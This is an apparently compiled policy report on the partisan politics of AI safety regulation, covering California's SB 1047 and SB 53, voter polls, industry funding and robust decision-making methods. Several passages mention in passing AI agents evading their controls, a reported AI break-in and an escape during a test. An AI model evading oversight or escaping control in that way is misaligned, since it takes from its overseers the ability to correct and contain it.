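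The argument over California's AI safety bill was bitter, but it did not follow party lines and was largely among Democrats and among AI companies. According to Global Relay's *Newsom vetoes historic California AI safety bill*, Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic eventually supported it after first opposing it. Nine Californian members of Congress, including the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, asked the governor to veto it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also objected, saying the bill could drive businesses out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, was a Democrat, as were Pelosi and the governor, Gavin Newsom, while Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump.

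Newsom's veto message acknowledged the danger, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered (Michigan Public, 2024). He also feared that strict rules would slow useful innovation. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. The two sides therefore disagreed about how heavy the bill's burden on companies was, as well as whether the danger justified it.

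In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bill united its opponents, who included companies protecting their own interests as well as scholars and people who wanted faster technological progress. In their experience, many of the scholars and supporters of faster progress thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the reasons for the bill convinced only people who already shared its assumptions about AI.

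This explanation is plausible and would apply to any law based on a disputed danger. Its main weakness is that it rests on conversations with opponents of the bill, whose doubts Narayanan and Kapoor largely share. Companies that disliked the cost might have fought the same rules whatever reason Wiener gave for them.

What happened next provides a rough test. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

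| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addressed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Main legal threat | Lawsuits over harm or imminent danger | Fines for breaking the rules on publishing and reporting |

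SB 53 still addressed catastrophic risk, which it defines to include a model escaping its developer's control. But it required much less of companies, mainly that they publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom had rejected one bill about AI catastrophe and accepted another, which suggests that he objected more to the first bill's rules than to its rationale. That fits what Jacobson and colleagues found about policy tools.

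The comparison is better than most because the sponsor and the governor were the same, but it covers only two bills, and other things changed between them. Newsom appointed a group of experts after the veto, and SB 53 drew on their report. AI models had also become more capable, which may have made the danger more believable.

### What voters in each party want

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI regulation in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed them in February and March, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* gives the results by party. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked about a formal review of powerful models before release, as the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. Navigator Research, a pollster that advises progressives, published *More Anxious than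 Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in October. That month, a team at the University of Southern California (USC) polled 2,980 people; Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, gives the results.

| Pollster | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
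| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% | 24 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Support formal review before release | 76% | 63% | 64% | 12 points |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 points |
| USC, October | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 72% | 68% | 18 points |

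Most Republicans and most Democrats took the same side in every poll. The Annenberg and USC questions were nearly identical, and support was higher in October by 15 points among Republicans and 9 points among Democrats, which made the gap between them six points smaller. Different pollsters use different samples, so this is weak evidence that the gap shrank. It is also some evidence that the gap was not growing rapidly, since the October poll followed weeks of prominent warnings about AI. Interest in AI had grown. The share of people who told Navigator Research that AI should be among the government's top five priorities rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August and 21 per cent in October.

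A poll that repeats the same question is a better measure of change. In 2023, the year of the first extinction statement, 59 per cent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, as Mahoning Matters reported. Republican concern then fell while Democratic concern rose. By June 2025 the two were nearly equal, at 50 and 51 per cent, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

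Americans are more divided when a question involves the current government. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well, according to Pew figures reported by Tech Brew (2025) and The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* confirms that the parties had swapped positions on this question by February 2026. The change of president is a much simpler explanation for this than a change in how people talk about extinction.

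Opinions of AI itself also vary by party. In a poll taken in late February and early March 2026 and reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), 33 per cent of Republicans were positive about AI and 33 per cent were negative. Among Democrats, 20 per cent were positive and 56 per cent were negative.

Questions about losing control of AI produced some of the smallest gaps between the parties. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans said developers should not build such systems until people could control them, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. Few people would object to control in principle, so the wording probably increased agreement. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one party has this fear.

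The parties differ more over how to deal with other countries. In a May 2026 poll for Fox News, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A Politico poll in September found that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that they were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. Someone can fear extinction from AI and still reject the international agreement that many of the best-known people warning about it want.

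Neither party has clearly won the issue. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll found that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

### The reaction to Amodei's plans

People who debate AI professionally are more divided than voters. After Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September 2026, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic." Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October, lawmakers and White House officials regarded the heads of AI companies as a political liability.

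The administration did cooperate to some extent. On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged outside evaluators to work inside the companies, as he had proposed. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that a large laboratory with one family of models can easily absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that these costs would be much harder on the many firms that adapt small models for business customers (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

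If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a laboratory with sales of $20 billion and 40 per cent from a start-up with sales of $50 million. The objection is strong if the law covers both. Amodei wants his rules to apply to companies at or near the frontier, so most of the firms Sacks describes could be exempt. But exempting them would bring back Newsom's worry about dangerous small models. Sacks invests in technology companies and so has an interest in light regulation, while Amodei has an interest in rules that his company can afford and some competitors cannot.

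Amodei also faces suspicion from outside the right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

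Some people who fear extinction thought the plan was too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He expected making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

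Activists, officials and company heads differ widely in these responses, and some are openly contemptuous, but they do not form two party blocs. Sacks and Noah both worry about capture but draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Lifland and Amodei disagree about a pause, though both fear losing control.

### Who pays for the argument

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was behind attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or said existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

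All nine became much more common after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that received more than 170 million views. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that the AI industry supports, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known connection to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who saw the warnings as company hype.

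Johnston admits that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve the same suspicion. His method cannot show how the two sides compare, because he looked for accounts that attacked safety advocates but did not similarly collect posts that attacked their opponents. A sudden rise in posts could mean that somebody coordinated them, or that many people were reacting to the same news.

Both sides spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including some from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures cover only early funding for the 2026 campaign. Andreessen Horowitz profits when the start-ups it invests in grow quickly, and Anthropic could gain from rules that bind its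 rivals.

Donors to the two sides are not neatly divided by their beliefs about extinction either. Brockman helped fund a campaign against strict state regulation, but in November 2026 he and Altman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Because each side supports both Republicans and Democrats, their spending could make the argument more bitter without dividing voters by party.

### Rival explanations

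Many people judge a policy partly by which politicians support it. In September 2026, *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 40 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats approved of how Trump was handling AI policy. When the same people were asked about their top priority in AI, 73 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats chose safety over innovation. The gap between the parties was 36 points when the question named Trump and 7 points when it didn't. The questions also differed in substance, so his name may not explain the whole difference, but the contrast fits the reversal in Pew's figures on trust.

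Cues have not yet had the same effect on support for regulation. Most Republicans still wanted more regulation in October, after Trump had called the fears a hoax. This could change if the issue becomes a test of party loyalty. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh. If they write an AI bill and Trump opposes it, voters would have a much clearer cue.

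Republicans are usually more suspicious of government rules for business, whatever the reason for the rules. This was one of the clearest differences between the parties among the legislators Jacobson and colleagues surveyed. Among voters, AI seems to be an exception. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about regulating business in general and about regulating AI. The parties' answers differed by at least 34 points on business, but by only about 9 on AI. Demand Progress is a progressive group that wants stronger regulation, and its questions may have favoured that view, but the difference between the two gaps is large. It also suggests that the gap on AI could grow if voters come to see AI regulation as an ordinary dispute about business.

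People may support or oppose rules according to whom they expect to benefit. Idaho's bail insurers backed regulation because AI threatened them, while Colorado's insurers opposed it because they wanted to use AI. Navigator Research found that among people worried about their own finances or the country's economy, 49 per cent were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who were confident. That 20-point gap is wider than the 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. The economic and partisan divides overlap, because people tend to think better of the economy when their own party holds the presidency.

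**Industry spending** can fund attacks and help candidates who oppose regulation. It probably explains some of the hostility in Washington and on social media, but it does not explain the 2021 votes well, because AI developers had barely begun to organise in the states by then.

The extinction framing may have contributed in a narrower way, by giving opponents something to ridicule. The insult "doomer" works only against someone who predicts doom, and the attacks Johnston counted increased when warnings were most prominent, though also just as new laws began to look possible. A campaign for a heavy tax on AI might have provoked the same companies and politicians, who would have used a different insult. On the available evidence, the framing is therefore a plausible cause of dislike between activists, but an unlikely main cause of the gap between Republican and Democratic voters.

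### How to isolate the framing

Researchers could separate these causes by giving people the same bill with randomly chosen reasons for it. Some participants would read that the bill reduces the risk of extinction, some that it prevents cyberattacks on hospitals, some that it protects jobs, and some no reason at all. The researchers would also vary whether the bill's supporter is a Republican, a Democrat, the head of an AI company or nobody in particular. Half the participants would see a rule requiring companies to publish safety plans, and the other half a rule letting the government block a model.

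The researchers would look for a change in the gap between the parties. Suppose 75 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans support the bill when they read no reason for it. If the extinction reason raised these figures to 80 and 70, it would have increased support without widening the gap. If the figures became 80 and 60, the gap would have doubled. The researchers would then check whether the other reasons had the same effect, since any alarming message might widen the gap.

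To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change in the gap, such a study would need about 12,500 people just to compare the extinction reason with no reason. To measure dislike as well as disagreement, it should ask participants how warmly they feel towards people on the other side. It should also contact them again some weeks later, after some have read a reply from a politician in their own party, because a warning that unites people at first might divide them once their leaders respond.

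Surveys of voters don't measure how legislators respond to a framing, and legislators rarely answer surveys themselves. An organisation already promoting a model bill could send it to every state legislator with one of two covering letters, chosen at random, one about extinction and one about cyberattacks. Both letters would have to be honest. Researchers could then count how many Republicans and Democrats agreed to sponsor the bill after each letter. This would measure what legislators did, and the results would not depend on who chose to fill in a questionnaire.

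## How can a policy be chosen when no one agrees on the probabilities?

Legislators who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe still have to vote on the same bill. Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the policy that suits the prediction, an approach that Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND call "predict-then-act". This works well when everyone trusts the forecast, but otherwise opponents can defeat a policy by casting doubt on the forecast, even if the policy would have been sensible under several other forecasts. Supporters then have a reason to sound more certain than their evidence allows, as Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues observe in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history of how the United Nations' climate panel has handled uncertainty.

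RAND's researchers argued about this problem during the 1982 Falklands war. They had built detailed combat simulations to help the American military choose weapons. While the British fleet was still sailing south, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying the simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful an insight could be if it came from a model nobody trusted to predict anything.

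RAND eventually settled on using such models to test plans. An analyst can run a model under hundreds of assumptions and see which plans still work. A British admiral, for example, could have checked whether a fleet would cope if enemy missiles worked better than expected, as one missile did. RAND calls this method robust decision-making. The analyst starts with a proposed policy and searches for futures in which it would fail.

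### How robust decision-making works

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency had adopted a 25-year plan to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but the plan did not account for climate change.

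The work begins with four lists: what people want to achieve, what they could do, what they are uncertain about and cannot control, and which models connect their actions to the results. The agency wanted a reliable supply at a reasonable cost. It could recycle more water or store the surplus from wet years, and it was uncertain about future rainfall and the price of imported water. RAND built a computer model of the region's water system. For an AI law, the aims might include fewer deaths and faster medical progress, the options might include licences and inspections, and the uncertainties might include the speed of AI progress and the reliability of safety tests.

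RAND then ran the 2005 plan through 200 futures, each with its own combination of assumptions. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 futures. Nobody knew how likely each future was, so this does not mean the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing.

The analysts next looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and they caused high costs only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount soaking into the ground fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The managers could prepare for that combination instead of arguing about the climate in general.

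They then revised the plan. In one version, the agency would take the same first steps but compare supply with demand every five years, and act if the gap passed a set limit. This reduced failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also started some recycling and storage projects early, which failed in 25 futures. Making every early improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

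The limit on the gap between supply and demand is a trigger, an observable event that people agree in advance will change the policy. People agree on triggers last, although they often return to earlier steps when the results change their minds about what they want.

A second case in the same RAND summary is closer to AI, because it involved hostile people and unpredictable politicians. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government set up a programme to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the programme in 2007, it wanted to know whether this would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay anyway. The Treasury and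 the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that this share would be zero, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other share, the programme would save them money, and Congress renewed it.

RAND still used probabilities in that study. A company that advises insurers provided estimates of the chance of an attack, and RAND examined how wrong those estimates could be before the conclusion changed.

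Choosing a model would be the hardest step for AI policy. The water agency's analysts could check their models against records of past rainfall and demand, but nobody has a record of how licences affect the chance of losing control of AI. Analysts could use several rival models, perhaps one of Kasirzadeh's sudden catastrophe and another of the gradual kind, and look for a policy that did acceptably well in all of them. But running the models ten thousand times would not reveal a danger that they all leave out.

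### Adaptive pathways

A policy can have several triggers, each leading to a different next step. Planners call the possible sequences adaptive pathways. They work out the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its aims, and which policies could then replace it. Suppose a dyke can protect a town until the sea has risen by one metre, and a storm barrier can protect it up to two metres. The town can plan without predicting when the sea will rise by a metre, as long as it knows how long the barrier takes to build, watches the sea level, and keeps houses off the barrier's site.

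Auckland Council gives flood frequency as an example of a trigger. When floods exceed an agreed frequency, the city should change course before serious damage occurs. Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, report that flood managers elsewhere in New Zealand learned the method through a game and then used it to write a long-term plan.

An AI pathway might begin with outside tests and compulsory reports of serious incidents. If the tests showed that AI agents could regularly evade their controls, the government would introduce licences. If AI systems were doing most of the work of improving their successors, it would also impose waiting periods between generations of models. The government could return to lighter rules if several years of tests found no problem. To keep licensing available, it would have to pass the necessary law and train inspectors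 before it needed them.

A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government wants licences in force before AI agents can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and a licensing office takes a year to set up. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every six months, the government must start work when agents can complete 40-hour tasks. If the length doubles every four months, the government must start when they can complete 20-hour tasks. A government that expected the slower pace but got the faster one would open its office four months too late.

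Triggers should also give few false alarms. Rare disasters make poor triggers because too few occur to show a trend. Near misses happen more often, but people have to agree on what counts as one. If a law passed in 2025 had named a break-in by AI agents as a trigger, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 would have brought new rules into force without another vote. Officials might still have argued about whether an escape during a test counted.

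AI companies know about most near misses before anyone else does, so a trigger would work only if they were required to report them. A developer could try to keep its test scores just below the limit, and a new government could cancel the trigger.

People with opposite expectations may both find a trigger easier to accept than an immediate rule. Someone who thinks loss of control will never happen should expect a well-designed trigger for it to impose little burden, because nothing will set it off. Someone who expects loss of control gets a promise of action without first having to convince the sceptics. Either may still refuse, the sceptic because of possible false alarms and the pessimist because the warning could come too late.

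### Three ways to compare policies

A government that has tested several policies still has to choose one. Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from policy *a* in future *s*, and *p*(*s*) the probability of that future. These are the usual measures:

- Expected loss of *a* = the sum, over all futures, of *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*)
- Worst-case loss of *a* = the largest value of *L*(*a*, *s*) in any future
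- Regret of *a* in *s* = *L*(*a*, *s*) − the smallest loss from any available policy in *s*
- Maximum regret of *a* = its largest regret in any future

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that future. Policies can be compared by expected loss, worst-case loss or maximum regret. Lower is better on each measure, and only expected loss requires probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald is associated with choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, and Leonard Savage with choosing the one with the smallest maximum regret.

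Suppose a government is choosing between three policies: introducing no new rules, requiring a licence for every powerful model, or monitoring AI development and tightening the rules when agreed triggers occur. It considers four futures, in which AI might change slowly, advance quickly but safely, cause widespread misuse, or escape human control. The losses below are invented, and they include both the harm done by AI and the benefits that rules prevent.

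| Policy | Slow change | Fast and safe change | Widespread misuse | Loss of control | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Licensing | 30 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 8 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

Licensing has the smallest worst-case loss, at 50. A policy's regret in each future is its loss minus the smallest loss any policy has in that future. If AI causes widespread misuse, for example, licensing is the best policy, with a loss of 20. Having no new rules would lead to a loss of 60, so its regret is 40.

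| Policy | Slow change | Fast and safe change | Widespread misuse | Loss of control | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Licensing | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 8 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Monitoring has the lowest maximum regret. It is the best policy in only one future, where it ties with having no new rules, but in every future it is at most 10 units worse than the best policy.

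Now suppose the government assigns a probability of 0.85 to slow change and 0.05 to each of the other futures. The expected loss is then 8.5 with no new rules, 11.55 with monitoring and 30.25 with licensing. Each policy is therefore best on one of the three measures, so officials who agree on every number in the first table can still disagree about what to do.

The worst-case measure depends only on the worst future. Licensing would still rank first on it if it led to losses of 49 units in each of the other three futures, where it might do no good. Regret includes the losses from both unnecessary rules and missing ones, so it reflects both the accelerationists' main fear and that of the people who warn about extinction.

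The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between judging policies by their best outcomes and judging them by their worst. An official chooses a degree of optimism between 0 and 1, gives that weight to each policy's smallest loss and the remaining weight to its largest, and picks the policy with the lowest weighted loss. In this example, that policy is licensing if the degree of optimism is below about 0.45, monitoring if it is between about 0.45 and 0.83, and no new rules if it is higher. The official no longer needs a probability for each future, but colleagues may still disagree about the degree of optimism.

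### What people would have to believe

Analysts can also work backwards from a policy to the probabilities that would justify it. For example, an analyst can hold the chances of fast, safe change and of widespread misuse at 5 per cent each and vary the chance of loss of control, with slow change making up the rest. Having no new rules gives the lowest expected loss if the chance of loss of control is below about 11 per cent. Monitoring is best between 11 and 63 per cent, and licensing is best above that. Two officials who put the chance at 15 and 60 per cent could stop arguing about it, because monitoring is the best policy on both estimates.

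*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates the method on the larger problem of whether governments should use carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology or both to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. In the original study, published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert used a model with 30 uncertain quantities. They kept 1,611 futures that were consistent with the past fifty years of economic growth and energy use but differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions by mid-century.

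Taxes alone worked best when climate damage was small and businesses adopted new technology easily. In other futures, the combination was better. The combination usually did only slightly worse where taxes alone were best, but taxes alone could do much worse in the other futures. Someone who doubted that climate change would be serious could therefore support the combination as protection against being wrong. The researchers also had a computer search for futures that would contradict their conclusion, and it found none. The search was a good test of the conclusion within the model, but it did not test the model itself.

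### If the worst case is ten times worse

The losses in the AI example are as open to dispute as the probabilities. Suppose a critic says that loss of control would be ten times as bad as in the first table. The losses in that future become 1,000 with no new rules, 500 with licensing and 600 with monitoring. The losses in the other futures stay the same.

| | No new rules | Licensing | Monitoring with triggers |
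|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret with the original losses | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Maximum regret with loss of control ten times worse | 500 | 30 | 100 |

Licensing now has the smallest maximum regret. The change happens when loss of control is three times as bad as in the first table, so officials only have to agree on whether it is more or less than three times as bad. People who count only those now alive may still answer differently from people who count all future generations, so robust decision-making does not remove the dispute over how bad the worst case is.

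A larger loss also changes which probabilities would justify each policy. Having no new rules is now best only if the chance of loss of control is below about 1.3 per cent, and licensing is best above about 17 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the final median was 0.12 per cent for the sceptics and 20 per cent for the worried group. If those were their probabilities of loss of control, the sceptics would still choose no new rules and the worried group would still choose licensing.

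If the probability is still 5 per cent, the lowest expected loss is now 38.55, from monitoring. Licensing has the lowest maximum regret because maximum regret does not depend on how unlikely a future is. This brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

People may also dispute how well each policy works. If criminals and foreign laboratories ignored the licensing rules, licensing might reduce the larger loss only from 1,000 to 600, as monitoring does. Monitoring would then again have the lowest maximum regret, at 8.

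The loss figure for monitoring depends on how often warnings come in time. Suppose that, in the original example, a government would lose 50 with a timely warning and 100 without one. An average loss of 60 then means that a warning comes in time in 80 per cent of cases. Monitoring would still beat licensing on maximum regret if that fell to 50 per cent, but not if it fell below 40. When loss of control is ten times worse, monitoring would beat licensing only if a warning came in time in more than 94 per cent of cases. The calculation therefore still needs a probability for a timely warning, although it doesn't need one for loss of control.

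The government could revise the policy, as the water agency did. Suppose it combines monitoring with an emergency power to stop a training run, and has inspectors ready to use that power. The losses become 12 under slow change, 12 under fast and safe change, 25 under widespread misuse and 52 under loss of control. The maximum regret is 12 with the original losses and 20 if loss of control is ten times worse, so the new policy does nearly as well as simple monitoring in the first case and better than licensing in the second. Licensing would again be the better choice by this measure only if loss of control were more than 15 times as bad as first assumed. A better design can leave fewer people with reason to disagree, if anyone can find one that works as hoped.

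### How the lists can affect the answer

Some analysts prefer to count the futures in which a policy does acceptably well. *Deep Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes for the university course CEVE 421/521, warns that such measures depend on the range of scenarios, so choosing the scenarios is much like choosing a probability distribution. If a loss of 25 or less is acceptable, licensing and having no new rules each succeed in two of the four futures in the original example. If the analysts add four more versions of slow change, having no new rules succeeds in six of the eight futures and licensing in two. Adding four versions of widespread misuse instead would reverse the scores.

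Adding copies of the same future does not change maximum regret, but adding one extreme future can decide the result. The result also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose a complete halt to AI development is added to the list, with losses of 60, 70, 30 and 5 in the four original futures. Its maximum regret is 60, so nobody using this measure would choose it. But the halt reduces the lowest available loss under loss of control by 45, which raises the other policies' regrets in that future by the same amount. Monitoring's maximum regret becomes 55 and licensing's becomes 45, so licensing now has the lowest maximum regret.

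The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised the measure for this reason in 1954. Campaigners could change the recommendation by getting an extreme policy onto the list, even if that policy had no chance of being chosen. One precaution is to leave out policies that nobody could carry out, but people may disagree about which those are. For example, some think a worldwide halt is impossible, while others think it is the only policy that would work.

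In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to experts publishing scenarios without probabilities, because officials, who know less, would then supply their own. His worry is reasonable, and robust decision-making can partly address it. Analysts can repeat their comparison of policies using several sets of probabilities from different experts, and report where the best policy changes. Officials then see what the experts believe and how much the choice of policy depends on it.

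In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, Clayton (2026) argues that modelled futures often fail to guide action partly because people cannot easily imagine them. The article is a theoretical argument rather than an experiment. A story can make a future easier to imagine, though it can mislead. Exercises in which officials act out a future can also help.

### Can this analysis repair public debate?

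In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions in a complex and fast-changing world can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He thinks the way experts give advice has contributed to the hostility of public debate, and writes that planning for deep uncertainty "can repair the fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public.

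In November 2025, Lempert's *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* urged experts to stop asking what will happen and instead help find policies that would turn out well whatever happens. A newspaper version, *How to give expert advice in transformational times* (Lempert, 2025), describes a meeting of climate scientists near Brisbane about 15 years earlier. Weeks before the scientists arrived, days of extreme rain had ended years of extreme drought and flooded the city. The public would have lost trust in experts who had confidently predicted more drought. Experts could have given useful advice if they had tested the city's plans against both drought and flood.

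He argues that experts who are open about what they do not know have less to lose when events surprise them. He also argues that people can discuss a plan without first giving up their beliefs, because the analysis includes the future each of them expects. Lempert and colleagues describe the aim as agreement on what to do, which is often easier to reach than agreement on the underlying facts.

The Inland Empire case is the most direct evidence for Lempert's argument. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency build support for its plan among its customers, including some who doubted climate change. But the account comes from the organisation that did the analysis, and it gives no figures for how many doubters supported the plan or how many would have supported it anyway.

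Governments have used the methods in much larger disputes. The US Bureau of Reclamation worked with the seven states that share the Colorado River to find ways of coping with shortages. Costa Rica used the methods to test its climate commitments, and the Dutch government uses adaptive pathways to plan for floods and water shortages. But people can agree about where a system is vulnerable and still disagree about who should pay to protect it. The Colorado River states missed a federal deadline in November 2025 to agree on how to share the water after 2026.

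Nobody has yet shown that robust decision-making reduces polarisation. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* states that the approach can restore trust in science, but reports no measurements of trust before and after its use. Researchers have tested some of the charts and tools in laboratories and workshops. These tests can show whether people understand them, but not whether hostile camps come to dislike each other less. To find out, researchers would have to measure opinions and feelings before and after the process, and compare the participants with similar people who received an ordinary forecast.

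A doubter in the Inland Empire could have backed the water plan without changing any opinion about the climate. Issue polarisation would have been as wide as before, but it would no longer have prevented a decision. Lerman (2026) treats reducing partisan polarisation and improving policy as different goals that probably need different kinds of public participation, so a government could achieve one without the other.

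The method may also assume too much goodwill. *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021) argues that people in polarised societies do not readily leave the communities that share their view of the world, so a process that relies on discussion to change their minds may fail. The paper draws on an Italian project in which the public helped to design policy, and concludes that lasting compromises do not require people to agree on values.

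Her article responds to *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020), which addresses disputes where people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Much of the argument about AI is of this kind. Lempert and Turner propose analysing the decision separately for each worldview, using that group's own aims and assumptions, and then looking for policies that several groups could accept. They demonstrated this with a simple model of a polluted lake, not with opponents in a real dispute.

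Analysts could test an AI policy separately under the assumptions of someone who expects superintelligence to be fatal, someone who fears that rules will entrench a few companies, and someone who worries most about China. Compulsory incident reporting might do acceptably well under all three sets of assumptions, while a licence that only the largest companies could afford would fail under the second. Each group could accept incident reporting for its own reasons.

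This process would be harder to run for AI policy than for water planning. The Inland Empire's customers all wanted a reliable supply, and they could check the agency's records. In AI policy, much of the evidence belongs to companies that would gain or lose from the result, and the camps already accuse one another of acting in bad faith. People who distrust whoever chose the futures and estimated the losses are unlikely to accept a policy just because it has the smallest maximum regret.

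## How are scenarios used in AI policy, and what are the objections?

Comparing policies by regret requires estimating what each policy would lose in every future. Officials who use scenarios to plan for AI usually don't make these estimates. They describe a few possible futures in detail, ask how a plan would fare in each, and try to fix the plan where it fails.

### Five British futures

The British government's current scenarios are in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. It updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For that earlier set, the office and more than 70 experts chose five questions that were important and hard to answer, such as how capable AI would become and whether countries would cooperate. Two extreme answers to each question gave 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible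 ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

For 2026 the office made job losses a separate, sixth question, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
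| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
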